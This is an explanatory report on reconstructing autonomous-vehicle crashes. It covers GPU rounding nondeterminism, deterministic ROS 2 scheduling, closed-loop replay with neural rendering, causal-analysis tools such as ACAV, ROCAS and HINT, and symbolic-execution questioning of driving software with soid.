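(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both lines would equal 1 in ordinary arithmetic. In a computer, the result depends on which operation comes first.

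A driving network adds up long lists of products. A graphics processor (GPU) divides each list among many small computing units and then combines their partial sums. If it adds the partial sums as they become ready, their order can change from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) examined deterministic replacements for these additions, which give the same result on every run, and how much slower they are.

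Cooper and colleagues report that standard maths libraries usually give the same result every time on a single GPU. Different GPU models are a bigger problem, because the library uses a different procedure for each. In tests on three NVIDIA GPU models, none of seven matrix multiplications gave identical results on all three. Where the results from two models differed, 88–99% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

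Some software also times several procedures for the same calculation and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this timing on the same GPU, the selected procedure changed for one of nine matrix shapes, because two procedures were almost equally fast. An investigator therefore needs to know which chip and which procedure the car used.

Engineers can fix the order of every addition. Cooper and colleagues did this for the layers that do most of a language model's arithmetic, and those layers then gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three GPU models. Their version ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method that works across GPU models. Fixing the order still slows the computation, and they put the slowdown from another method, which works only within one GPU model, at about 20% for matrix multiplication.

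Using integers avoids the problem, because adding them involves no rounding. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on Raspberry Pi computers. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, switching only the software backend changed the output for all 1,000 images but none of the labels. With 8-bit integers, every output matched bit for bit across four devices and both backends. Outputs can still differ on some Intel and AMD processors, because one of their instructions caps intermediate sums that grow too large.

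In some early runs, the software accepted a request for one backend but silently used the other, so those runs were excluded from the evidence. A car's recorder should save which backend actually ran, since the settings file may name a different one.

### When a tiny difference changes the decision

A difference of a few millionths rarely matters to a car's steering, but it can matter when the software compares a number with a cut-off. For example, Uber's emergency rule in Tempe delayed braking for a second if the car needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared.

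Suppose a car follows this rule, without Uber's separate limit on abrupt changes in braking, and is travelling at 14 metres per second, 14 metres from a pedestrian. The braking needed to stop in time is *v*²/2*d*, or 196/28, which is exactly 7 metres per second squared. The software brakes at once, and in theory the car just stops in time. If rounding makes the distance 13.999999 metres, the required braking becomes about 7.0000005. The software then detects an emergency and waits for a second, during which the car reaches the pedestrian.

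In the Tempe crash, stopping in time would have required braking at about 8.5 metres per second squared, which was well away from the cut-off, so rounding in that calculation made no difference. Investigators should check how far the decisive number was from its cut-off before they spend weeks trying to make the replay match every bit.

Labels need more caution because a rounding difference can decide between two labels with almost equal scores. In software like Uber's, which erased the woman's tracking history at each change of label in Tempe, the consequences would last beyond a single frame. A rounding difference could likewise make a network that ranks candidate paths switch from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right.

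### Keeping the software in order

Three papers from 2026 offer ways to make ROS 2 programs run in a fixed order. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) puts all the nodes into one process and runs the callbacks one at a time. A simulated clock stands still until every ready callback has finished, then jumps to the next timer. A slow computer takes longer but runs the callbacks in the same order.

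One test of RSLCPP used a group of nodes designed so that their results depend on the order in which callbacks run. Each callback pauses for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds, then replaces a stored number with a scrambled combination of that number, the time and the callback's input. The final numbers were identical in all 600 runs, 100 on each of six processors. A second test used a real program that estimates a vehicle's movement from lidar scans. Under ordinary ROS 2, the program's error varied between runs on two processors, and the program failed completely on the slowest. Under RSLCPP, every run on every processor gave the same result.

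The method makes a single complex simulation slower because only one callback runs at a time. A callback that waits for a reply can stop the whole simulation. The frozen clock doesn't count computing time, so engineers have to add artificial delays to represent it. Sagmeister and colleagues built RSLCPP for simulation and debugging, not for cars on the road.

Teper and colleagues' tool automatically converts ROS 2 programs to Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs in a fixed order. It reads the source code and launch files, identifies which callbacks exchange messages, and generates a coordinator that calls the original callbacks unchanged. Every event has a logical time, and the coordinator handles events in order of logical time, however late their messages arrive. If two events reach a node at the same logical time, the coordinator follows an order written into the program.

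The main test ran the Autoware reference system, a 24-node benchmark that imitates a driving pipeline, in 20 one-minute runs. Its planner receives six kinds of message, which form 15 pairs. Under ordinary ROS 2, 12 of the pairs varied between runs by more than ten percentage points in how often one message came before the other. For three of these, the usual order reversed completely. Under Lingua Franca, no pair changed order.

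This consistency added delay. After start-up, the average time from lidar scan to control command ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds across the ordinary runs, but was always about 101 milliseconds under Lingua Franca. A car at 15 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in 101 milliseconds. The worst delays were nearly equal with and without Lingua Franca, at about 102 milliseconds, so a car designed for the worst case would lose little. Most of the delay arose because two timers fired together and the planner had to wait for its next turn to use the new data. Engineers can adjust the offset between the timers.

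Lingua Franca can coordinate several processes and computers, whereas RSLCPP needs everything in one process. But the converter does not accept programs in which several senders share a channel, a callback waits for a reply, or the structure changes during the run. A carmaker might have to redesign part of its software before converting it.

Huang and colleagues at Uppsala University fix when each callback reads and writes. A callback reads its inputs when something activates it and delivers its outputs after a set delay, even if it finishes early. In their example, a detector that starts work at 30 milliseconds always delivers its result at 55. The message arrives at 59, in time for the planner to use it at 60 in every run. A callback with nothing to send delivers an empty record, so the simulator can determine in advance which callbacks will run and what each must wait for.

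Huang and colleagues prove that the program's behaviour then doesn't depend on scheduling or on the computer, if each callback is deterministic. Knowing the dependencies also lets the simulator run many callbacks in parallel. Simulating ten seconds of driving by a fleet of 64 vehicles took 228 seconds when callbacks ran one at a time and 1 second on 256 processor cores. But an investigator usually has one car to examine, and a single copy of the Autoware benchmark ran only 3.7 times faster in parallel.

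Engineers must supply the delays themselves. If the delays were unrealistic, the simulated car would behave the same way in every run but differently from the real car. The scheme doesn't yet support programs whose structure changes during a run.

These methods control when callbacks run, but not how a GPU adds numbers inside one. The Uppsala proof assumes that a callback given the same inputs always produces the same result, and the Autoware benchmark replaces real networks with simple arithmetic. To replay a driving network exactly, engineers would need both a fixed order of callbacks and fixed arithmetic.

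### Repeating a simulation and reproducing a drive

A deterministic simulator always runs events in the same order, but a car running ordinary ROS 2 may have followed a different one. If the planner in the car used image 2 just before a crash, but the simulator always gives it image 3, engineers could run the simulation 600 times, get identical results and never see the decision that led to the crash. Identical results show that the simulator is repeatable, but engineers need to compare them with the original log to find out whether it reproduced the drive.

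To reproduce the drive directly, engineers need a record of the order of events. The debugger rr, which Mozilla used to catch tests that failed only occasionally, records a program's run so a developer can repeat it exactly. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) suggests similar control over randomness and scheduling for driving simulators.

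A car could save the start time of each callback and the number of each message it used. For the Autoware benchmark, which has 39 connections between nodes, this would add about 6 kilobytes a second to the record, assuming each connection carries ten messages a second and each entry takes 16 bytes. The raw images from the eight cameras in the earlier storage example take up more than 100,000 times as much. Saving the order of every addition inside a GPU would be impractical, so the carmaker has to fix that order in advance or accept small differences in the replayed results.

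If the car saved its inputs and outputs but not their order, engineers may still be able to work out the order. They can run the planner once with image 2 and once with image 3, and see which result matches the logged command. Checking one planning cycle at a time keeps the number of combinations manageable. The comparison fails if both images lead to the same command, though the choice of image then mattered less.

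A carmaker can avoid much of this work by making the car's software deterministic. Huang and colleagues point out that AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for car software, already includes fixed reading and writing times. The carmaker has to do this before the crash, because making the software deterministic afterwards doesn't recover what the old version did.

If the software cannot be run again, investigators can still study the log. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for ranking the possible causes of an incident in an autonomous heavy vehicle, using only the recording. Investigators can use the ranking to decide what to examine first, but it is weaker evidence than a replay that reproduces the fault.

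### Exact replay or many re-runs

Requiring a replay to match the recording exactly would avoid arguments over how close is close enough, but it would also exclude a lot of useful evidence, because a neural network can produce different outputs from the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it was set to choose the most probable word every time.

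Their own method first measures how much runs known to be correct differ. A checker then runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed, scores how far its output diverges from the output being checked, and compares that score with the scores from the correct runs. More than 98% of the tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect that someone had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

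Engineers could adapt this to cars by replaying hundreds of uneventful drives, measuring how much the replays normally differ from the recordings, and checking whether the crash replay differs more. But allowing for normal differences can hide real changes. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a small change in a sampling setting was harder to detect when the unaltered runs came from two kinds of GPU. A company that replays a crash on a different computer from the one in the car has to allow for larger differences, which makes mistakes or concealment harder to detect.

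Repeated runs can also show how often the software would make the same decision. Suppose engineers replay the seconds before a crash 1,000 times with realistic variations in timing, and the software orders braking in 990 of them. An exact replay, with the same inputs and outputs as the original run, would show only that the software failed to brake. The company could use the repeated runs to argue that the failure was rare. The injured person's lawyer could answer that a fleet meeting the same situation 10,000 times a year would fail to brake about 100 times. The estimated failure rate would be more useful than an exact replay to a court deciding whether the software was defective.

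A single run can be badly misleading when identical runs give different results. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, cite a study in which up to 74% of tests were flaky in this way in some driving-simulator configurations. For their own tests, on a lift system and a mobile robot, they replaced the single pass or fail with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. This takes much more computing time, so they did the full comparison only when necessary.

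A failure that appears in none of 300 independent re-runs could still have a true rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The variations between re-runs must also resemble those in the car, because an idle office computer won't produce the delays of a busy one on the road. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 cases. This doesn't imply an 85% chance of avoiding her, because Volvo chose the 20 walking patterns to cover a range, not to reflect how likely each one was.

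A company could also keep re-running the software until it gets a convenient result. Investigators should therefore agree with the company on the hardware, timing variations and number of runs before anyone sees the results, and ask for the results of every run.

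## Changing the scene and tracing the cause

In open-loop replay, the recorded scene can't react to what the car does. In closed-loop replay, engineers re-run the incident in a simulator. Each driving decision moves the simulated car, and its new position determines what the sensors detect next. Engineers can change one fact, such as a pedestrian's speed or a braking limit, and see whether the crash still happens.

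Small errors can build up in such a loop. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three end-to-end planners that performed almost equally well in open loop. One of them, UniAD, had a much larger error in closed loop, especially for predictions further ahead. A good open-loop result is therefore weak evidence of where a car would have ended up.

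### Rebuilding the scene

Engineers start with a map of the road and place the other road users where the car's sensors recorded them. They put the original software in the simulated car and run the scene unchanged. If the crash doesn't recur, the reconstruction lacks something important, and altered runs based on it prove little. If the crash does recur, they change only one factor and run the scene again, several times if the software's decisions vary between runs.

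Reproducing the crash is only a first check, since a poor reconstruction can produce a crash for the wrong reason. Engineers should also compare the simulated car's speed, path and intermediate outputs with the log, up to the impact.

How much of the scene engineers have to rebuild depends on the car's software. The planner in a modular system takes a list of objects, so they can move a pedestrian by changing a few numbers. An end-to-end network needs camera images, including views from places the real car never reached. A simulator such as CARLA draws these images from hand-made 3D models, which look somewhat artificial. Neural rendering learns the scene's appearance from the recorded images.

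Gaussian splatting, a widely used form of neural rendering, represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. A program adjusts their position, size, colour and transparency until pictures drawn from the original camera positions match the recorded images. It can then draw the scene from other positions. Each blob has a definite place, so an engineer can select the ones that form a parked van and move or delete them. *Real2Sim* (2026) combines this kind of editing with a physics simulation so objects in the rebuilt scene can interact.

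The images tend to get worse as the simulated car moves away from the original path, because the cameras never recorded the far side of the van. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), images from new viewpoints are still not good enough for closed-loop tests. It instead combines detailed models of the fixed surroundings with traffic data from roadside sensors. These sensors may also detect a pedestrian the car missed, but few crash sites have them.

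### When the images mislead the network

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, measured how much the images matter. They drove a research car along a 450-metre residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars narrowing the lane. An end-to-end network steered from the front camera while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then rebuilt the street in CARLA and had the same network drive it with two kinds of images:

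| | Real street | Gaussian-splatting images | CARLA's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of the route covered | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average distance outside it | – | 0.49 m | – |

The network had driven the real street three times without failing. With CARLA's own images, the car left the road twice and hit another car once, so someone who had only those runs would conclude that the network couldn't handle the street. Neural rendering removed the failures, but the car was still about half a metre outside the corridor for two-thirds of its path. An error of that size matters a lot when judging whether the car would have cleared a cyclist, though hardly at all when judging whether it stops at a red light.

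The test was also easier than reconstructing a crash. Cam2Sim rebuilds parked cars but not moving road users, and the simulated car stayed within a few metres of the recorded route, where rendering works best.

*FlowSim* (Wu and Marcos-Ramiro, 2026) predicts the network's internal representation of the scene without using images. It bases each prediction on the previous representation and a description of where everything is. The network's later layers then process the result as usual. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, much less than with the image-based simulators in the paper's comparison. The drawback for an investigator is that *FlowSim* replaces the network's own perception. It could help test whether the car would have braked for a pedestrian standing somewhere else, but not whether the network would have detected her in a lighter coat.

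### Road users who can't react

In the simplest closed-loop replay, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second, and engineers change the front car's software so that it brakes for a pedestrian at 5 metres per second squared. The front car stops after 3 seconds and 22.5 metres. The car behind had no reason to brake in the recording, so it would cover 45 metres in that time, and it hits the front car. The replay has replaced the original crash with one that an attentive driver would probably have avoided.

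In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, the woman kept walking steadily, whereas a real person might have hurried or stepped back on seeing the car slow down. Engineers can instead give the other road users a model of human behaviour, but then the result depends on the model. They can limit this problem by testing a range of reactions and reporting where the outcome changes. In the example, the cars don't touch if the driver behind brakes as hard as the car in front and reacts within 1.3 seconds, a figure that a court can weigh.

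*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) generated 131 simulated accidents to test a method of causal analysis, and excluded 21 in which the car had already stopped at its destination or another vehicle had hit it from behind. Excluding them is reasonable for studying the car's own mistakes, but the results don't cover the rear-end collisions that sudden braking can cause.

### Separating the vehicle from its surroundings

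To change the software while keeping the surroundings the same, engineers have to work out which part of the recorded motion each one caused. Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022) found a way to do this in *RVPLAYER*, mainly for drones and small ground vehicles. They designed the tool to investigate attacks, such as someone secretly changing a setting.

RVPlayer needs a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves when nothing disturbs it. While the vehicle runs, the recorder compares the model's prediction with the measured motion:

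disturbance ≈ measured acceleration − acceleration predicted from the vehicle's state and commands

The difference captures the combined effect of wind, friction and other outside forces without a sensor for each. The recorder saves it less often when it is small, which cut logging overhead by about 93%. After a crash, the simulator applies the saved disturbances to a simulated vehicle while the control software runs again, so investigators can test changed software under the same disturbances.

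In the main example, an attacker raises one of a drone's speed-control settings from 0.6 to 5.7. Nothing goes wrong for days, because the drone only flies straight or turns gently. Then it makes a sharp turn in a strong wind and crashes. In the replay, either cancelling the attacker's change or removing the wind prevents the crash, but cancelling an unrelated change does not.

A search program automates these trials by looking for the smallest set of changes that prevents the crash without altering the flight beforehand. Without the second condition, the program could prevent the crash by switching the drone off.

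Choi and colleagues also checked altered replays against real flights, which few other researchers have done. They recorded a drone flight with three changes of settings, replayed it with different combinations of those changes cancelled, and then flew the mission with the same combinations cancelled, five times each. The replays stayed close to the real flights. In their tests of ordinary replay, the average position error was below 0.73 metres for every vehicle and mission.

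There is less evidence for cars. Most of the 1,194 attacks in the evaluation involved recorded data from full-size cars, but the tests were of false sensor readings, not crashes in traffic. Other road users also respond to what a car does, while a drone mainly has to cope with wind, which doesn't respond to it. For cars, the method seems best suited to separating the effects of a slippery road or a crosswind from those of the software's commands.

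### Comparing the plan with what happened

ACAV searches the recording itself for causes. Sun and colleagues built it for Apollo, whose modules exchange readable messages. The program first divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds, the interval at which Apollo's fastest module publishes. If another module published nothing during a frame, the program carries over that module's last message.

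The program then describes each frame by its features, such as whether a junction is near, which road users are close and what the car is planning. It groups successive frames into segments, starting a new segment when enough of these features change. It discards any segment in which more than 80% of the frames have no junction, crosswalk, stop sign or relevant road user nearby.

On average, this removed 62% of the recording before the accident. It kept 94% of the critical frames, in which rules based on California's driver handbook and traffic laws had flagged a risky prediction or decision. Keeping only the last 8 seconds preserved 83%. The UN rule requires cars to save camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger, so in accidents like these the images would miss some of the critical moments.

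ACAV next draws a station-time graph for each critical frame. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is distance along the car's planned path, so the plan is a curve whose slope is the car's speed. Another road user appears as a rectangle covering the stretch of path they will block and the period when they will block it. If the curve crosses a rectangle, the plan leads to a collision.

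The program draws these rectangles twice, once from the car's predictions and once from what the later frames show the road users actually did. The comparison leads to one of five labels:

| What the comparison reveals | Label |
|---|---|
| The car had ranked the road user as safe to ignore, so the planner left them out | Wrong priority prediction |
| The curve misses the predicted rectangle but crosses the real one | Wrong trajectory prediction |
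| The curve crosses a rectangle because of a risky decision, such as overtaking at a junction | Wrong behavioural planning |
| The decision was reasonable, but the planned speed left too little room | Wrong motion planning |
| The plan was safe, but the car didn't follow it | Out of control |

ACAV can give one accident several labels. In one case, the car wrongly predicted what one vehicle would do and chose to overtake another at a junction. When it decided to yield, it was travelling at 10.83 metres per second and had less than 14 metres in which to stop. That required braking at 4.2 metres per second squared or more, which is possible on a dry road, but the car was skidding. ACAV reported the wrong prediction, the decision to overtake, the poorly planned speed and the skid.

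ACAV found causal events in 103 of 110 simulated accidents (93.64%). The other seven were light scrapes that its distance calculations weren't precise enough to analyse. The researchers confirmed the events by watching replays. The label "out of control" appeared in all 103 accidents because they all happened in rain or snow, so it doesn't help distinguish them. ACAV also never re-runs an accident with the supposed cause removed, so its causal events are well supported but still need to be tested to see whether the accident would have happened without them.

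To measure ACAV's accuracy, Sun and colleagues put eight known faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 accidents. ACAV identified the cause correctly in 96.44% of the accidents from prediction faults and 85.73% of those from planning faults. For this test, they treated an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. This rule works for a fault that is always switched on, but it is a poor general rule. In the Tempe crash, the four seconds of wrong predictions would be treated as the main cause instead of the one-second braking delay, just because they lasted longer.

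### Removing a truck, then changing a threshold

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, do test the causes they identify by re-running the accident. In their main example, a car driven by LAV stops abruptly in a roundabout, where another car could run into it. One of LAV's networks uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and ordinary code applies the brakes if the estimate is above 0.1. A red truck ahead looks a little like a red traffic light, so the estimate rises to about 0.2.

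ROCAS first rebuilds the accident in a simulator and makes small changes to the scene without changing the software. It may change a vehicle's speed, angle or colour, switch a traffic light, or remove a building. When it removes the truck, the car drives on, so the truck is the "triggering entity". ROCAS then restores the truck and changes the software's settings. Raising the braking threshold prevents the stop, but raising the speed limit doesn't.

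The program looks for the smallest change in settings, Δ*C*, that meets two conditions:

accident(*C* + Δ*C*, original scene) = false

Σ ‖*A*(*t*) − *A*′(*t*)‖ < *ε*

*C* stands for the original settings, and *A*(*t*) and *A*′(*t*) are the car's states at time *t* in the original and changed runs. The sum ends shortly before the accident, so the car has to reach the dangerous moment in nearly the same way as before.

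Apollo has 1,114 settings, too many to search blindly, so ROCAS first compares the messages between modules in two simulated runs, one with the accident and one in which a change to the scene prevented it. It scores each pair of messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different) and records when the score first rises above the usual noise. It then works backwards from the control commands to the module whose messages diverged first, and searches only that module's settings. This narrowed the search by 85.8% on average, and without it the search found nothing in 12 hours.

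Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, whose causes were known from earlier research. ROCAS found the responsible setting for ten types. Three types account for 116 of the accidents, so the test was less varied than it looks. The two types it failed on were collisions from the side or rear, and collisions with kerbs or plants when the car had no possible route. The driving software had no feature for handling either, so there was no setting to correct.

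A setting that prevents the accident isn't necessarily the right repair. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light meant for a different road, and ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that threshold, the car might also drive through a red light meant for it. The changed settings raised the success rate in 200 further simulations, but Feng and colleagues say a person still has to inspect how the software uses the setting. The large change suggests that the real problem was the network's failure to identify which light applied.

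### From the recording to the code

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HINT, a tool that searches for the faulty code without re-running the accident. HINT uses language models in two stages. It first finds when the car broke a formal condition, such as avoiding a collision, and draws the scene from above. It then tests hypotheses about each module by checking whether the module's output made sense given its inputs and whether that output explains what the car did next.

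In the second stage, HINT examines the suspected module's code. One language-model agent works out from the design documents what each part should do, while another, working separately, works out from the code what each part does. Neither sees the other's source material. HINT then ranks the parts by how badly the two accounts conflict. In one real Apollo bug, a car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle because a faulty filter, only a few lines in a module of more than 29,000, discarded correct forecasts of that vehicle's movement.

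Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 injected faults and nine real bugs. Starting from the recording, it placed the faulty class, a unit of code, among its top five candidates for seven of the nine real bugs, but ranked it first for only two. When HINT identified the wrong module, it had usually confused two neighbouring modules, where an error in one first became visible in the next. In every test, the failure followed the fault within five seconds, so the results don't extend to faults that take longer to cause a failure, like the drone's altered setting.

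Injected faults can make a tool look more accurate than it is. In the same tests, Anthropic's Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the correct module and listed the faulty function among its top ten suspects for 73.0% of the injected faults but only three of the nine real bugs. HINT's rate fell only from 90.5% to 88.9%, though one more missed bug would have lowered the second figure by 11 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their injected faults don't reflect real ones. An expert witness who cites a tool's accuracy should say whether the figure came from injected faults or real bugs.

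*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* used real incidents, 12 of them from Volvo's driverless haul trucks. Its workflow gives several language-model agents a shared timeline of the recording, and each agent uses a different method of analysis. The person who reports an incident often suggests a cause, which can bias everyone who reads it, so the workflow shows the suggestion to only one agent.

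In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter blamed the speed control. A single agent with the same tools and model as the workflow adopted that theory in all three of its explanations. A workflow agent that hadn't seen the theory found that a brief burst of speed had switched off the truck's search for undrivable ground. But the workflow ranks explanations higher when several agents reach them independently, so it ranked this one third. In a different incident, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory found the defect, so discarding the theory would also have been a mistake.

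The workflow found the faulty file in 10 of the 12 incidents and the single agent found it in eight, but the workflow's median cost was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs then judged the workflow's three best explanations for each incident. One engineer accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in four. In three incidents, the workflow identified the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what had gone wrong. A court should expect experts to disagree about a new crash, since these two disagreed this much even though they knew the actual repairs.

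### Several changes, each of them enough

In the drone example, cancelling the attacker's change would have prevented the crash, and so would calm weather. ROCAS found a similar case in Apollo. The software treated any vehicle moving slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, and the car it controlled hit one moving at 0.98. Raising that vehicle's speed to 1.2 prevented the collision, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.5. Both changes pass the but-for test, and the replays provide no basis for singling out either the vehicle's speed or the threshold as the cause.

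Choosing the smallest change still leaves the cause uncertain, because size depends on how it is measured. ROCAS's formula for scene changes, as written, adds the number of changes to their sizes in different units, so turning a truck by ten degrees can count as a larger change than moving it several metres. The search can also identify only causes that the program can alter, so a search through Apollo's settings could not show that the company should have kept two people in the car.

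People usually choose a cause by asking who should have acted differently. Nobody expects a slow driver to speed up a little to suit another car's software, so the threshold seems to be at fault. Wind is normal for a delivery drone, so people suspect the altered setting. These choices are sensible, but they rest on expectations about drivers and drones. The investigator should state those expectations so that the judge can reject them.

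Testing one change at a time can also miss a cause. In Tempe, preventing the collision might have required both removing the braking delay and raising the braking limit. A program that tested each change separately would then wrongly rule out both the delay and the limit as causes. Testing every pair of Apollo's settings would take about 620,000 runs, or 430 days at one minute per run, so investigators need other evidence to decide which combinations to test.

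### What remains for an end-to-end network

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reviewed only methods for modular systems, and they note that many of these need access to separate modules. Even with access to a network's intermediate forecast, an investigator who finds that the forecast was wrong may not have found the reason for the crash. When engineers train a network as a whole, its later layers can learn to compensate for errors in the forecast or to ignore it.

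The methods keep some of their uses, though:

| Method | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Closed-loop replay | Test whether moving or removing an object changes the outcome |
| RVPlayer | Separate outside forces from the car's commands, and test settings outside the network |
| ACAV | Check whether the plan was safe and whether the car followed it; compare forecasts with events if the network outputs forecasts |
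| ROCAS | Identify the object that triggered the accident |
| HINT | Search the ordinary code around the network |
| Volvo's haul-truck workflow | Build a timeline and look for faults in the surrounding software |

Feng and colleagues state the limit on ROCAS, and the other entries follow from the inputs each method needs. In the roundabout, ROCAS could identify a threshold as the cause only because someone had written "brake above 0.1" in ordinary code. If one network had turned the images directly into a braking command, the investigation would have traced the cause no further than the red truck.

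That finding would still be useful, since engineers could then repaint the truck, turn it or move it back to learn what kind of object sets off the braking. They would need a control, because erasing a truck from a rendered scene can leave smudges that also affect the network. If erasing a similar-sized object that shouldn't matter also changes the car's behaviour, the editing may be responsible.

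Engineers can also retrain the network. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looks at cases where an end-to-end planner failed by planning a path that would have hit something. A vision-language model sorts these failures by type of cause, using video overlaid with the planner's detections, forecasts and path. A second model generates new training videos of similar situations, and the planner is retrained on them. This corrected 62.5% of the failures on a public dataset and 49.8% on a company's own dataset.

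If the planner improves after being retrained on more videos of cyclists at dusk, a shortage of such examples is a plausible cause of the original failure. But retraining can change weights throughout the network, so something else in the new videos might have caused the improvement. Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash had the same weakness. A fairer test would retrain a second copy of the planner on the same number of unrelated videos and check whether it still fails.

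## Asking the software what it would have done otherwise

Each altered replay tests only one version of the scene. If engineers move a pedestrian to 20 different places and the car stops every time, it might still have failed at a 21st. For some programs, engineers can check every place at once by translating the code into logic instead of running a simulator. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called soid that does this after a crash.

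The paper's title compares the method to cross-examination. A lawyer can ask a human driver, "Would you have stopped if the other car had been signalling left?" and choose the next question after hearing the answer. With soid, an investigator can get proven answers to such questions from the driving software's code. These answers cover only the software's decisions. soid can establish that the software would have kept the car still, but the investigator needs a simulated re-run to find out whether that would have prevented the crash.

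### Running a program without fixed numbers

soid first lists everything the program could do in the situations of interest, a technique called symbolic execution. A small made-up program shows how this works. It decides whether a car should enter an intersection:

1. If the other car is signalling right, go.
2. Otherwise, if the other car is more than 20 metres away, go.
3. Otherwise, stop.

In an ordinary run, the program receives actual values, such as a left signal and 12 metres, and produces one decision. In symbolic execution, an engine runs it with symbols instead, here *s* for the signal and *d* for the distance. At the first rule, *s* could be "right" or something else, so the engine follows both branches and notes the condition for each. It ends up with every path through the program:

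| Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|
| *s* is right | Go |
| *s* is not right, and *d* > 20 | Go |
| *s* is not right, and *d* ≤ 20 | Stop |

Joined by "or", the three rows form one formula that describes everything the program can do.

A program with 30 independent yes-or-no tests has more than a billion possible paths, so checking a whole program before a car goes on sale is often impractical. The problem is smaller after a crash, because the log fixes most of the inputs and so rules out most of the paths.

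soid then passes the formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns an example. If none exist, the solver proves it. soid uses an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which combines the logic of "and", "or" and "not" with the rules of other theories, such as arithmetic.

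Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the small program could stop with the other car between 10 and 15 metres away. The investigator gives the solver the path formula, 10 ≤ *d* ≤ 15 and "stop", and it might return a left signal and a distance of 12 metres. If the investigator adds that the signal is "right", the solver finds that no values work, because the only path to "stop" requires a different signal.

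For its main tests, soid used the engine KLEE-Float to find the paths and the solver Z3 to check the formulas. Both handle floating-point numbers, so the answers account for rounding near a cut-off.

### From a logged moment to a family of situations

The main test is a simulated crash. The other car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn, but it drives straight on. The car under investigation enters the intersection and hits the side of the other car.

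The investigator picks the moment when the car released its brakes and turns the log entry into a formula, *φ*:

agent1_pos_x = 1.376 and … and agent1_signal = right

Here agent1 is the other car, and the dots stand for the remaining logged inputs. To ask about one different position, the investigator replaces 1.376 with, say, 1.250. To ask about many positions at once, the investigator replaces the equation with a range:

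1.0 ≤ agent1_pos_x ≤ 1.5

This defines a family of situations that match the real one except for the other car's position. A further condition excludes the real situation, so the answer can't be based on what actually happened. If the program stores positions as 64-bit numbers, the range contains more than two quadrillion positions, far too many to simulate one by one.

Everything before the chosen moment stays as recorded. After it, the surroundings stay frozen while the software makes its decision, so soid needs no model of traffic or of other drivers. Judson and colleagues also let the investigator "wave a magic wand" and change the moment in ways that could not have followed from the seconds before. This is convenient, but it can mislead if the software stores where it detected the other car earlier. If the investigator moves the car without changing that history, the car will appear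 to the software to have jumped sideways. The software may then respond to the jump, so the investigator should change the stored history as well.

### "Might" and "would"

The philosopher David Lewis distinguished what might have happened from what would have happened, and soid has a separate check for each:

- "Might" question: is *φ*′ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ *Π* ∧ *β* satisfiable?
- "Would" question: is (*φ*′ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ *Π*) → *β* valid?

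The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if … then". *φ*′ describes the family, *F* is the real situation, *Π* is the formula for the program's paths, and *β* is the behaviour in question, such as moving. A formula is valid if it is true for all values. The solver checks this by looking for a counterexample, a situation in the family where the software does something other than *β*.

"Would the car always move?" and "Might the car stay still?" are therefore two forms of the same question, and their answers must be opposite. If the investigator accidentally describes an impossible situation, such as a car that is both inside and outside the intersection, the answer to every "would" question is yes because no counterexample exists. An expert witness should confirm that the family contains at least one situation before relying on a yes.

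Judson and colleagues prove that their formulas give the right answers, provided that the symbolic execution captured exactly what the program can do.

### How the questioning proceeds

An investigation with soid repeats the same few steps:

1. The investigator starts with the log and an empty list of facts.
2. The investigator picks a moment and describes either the real situation or a family of altered ones.
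3. The investigator names a behaviour and, for an altered family, chooses "might" or "would".
4. soid finds the program's paths within that family, builds the formula and passes it to the solver.
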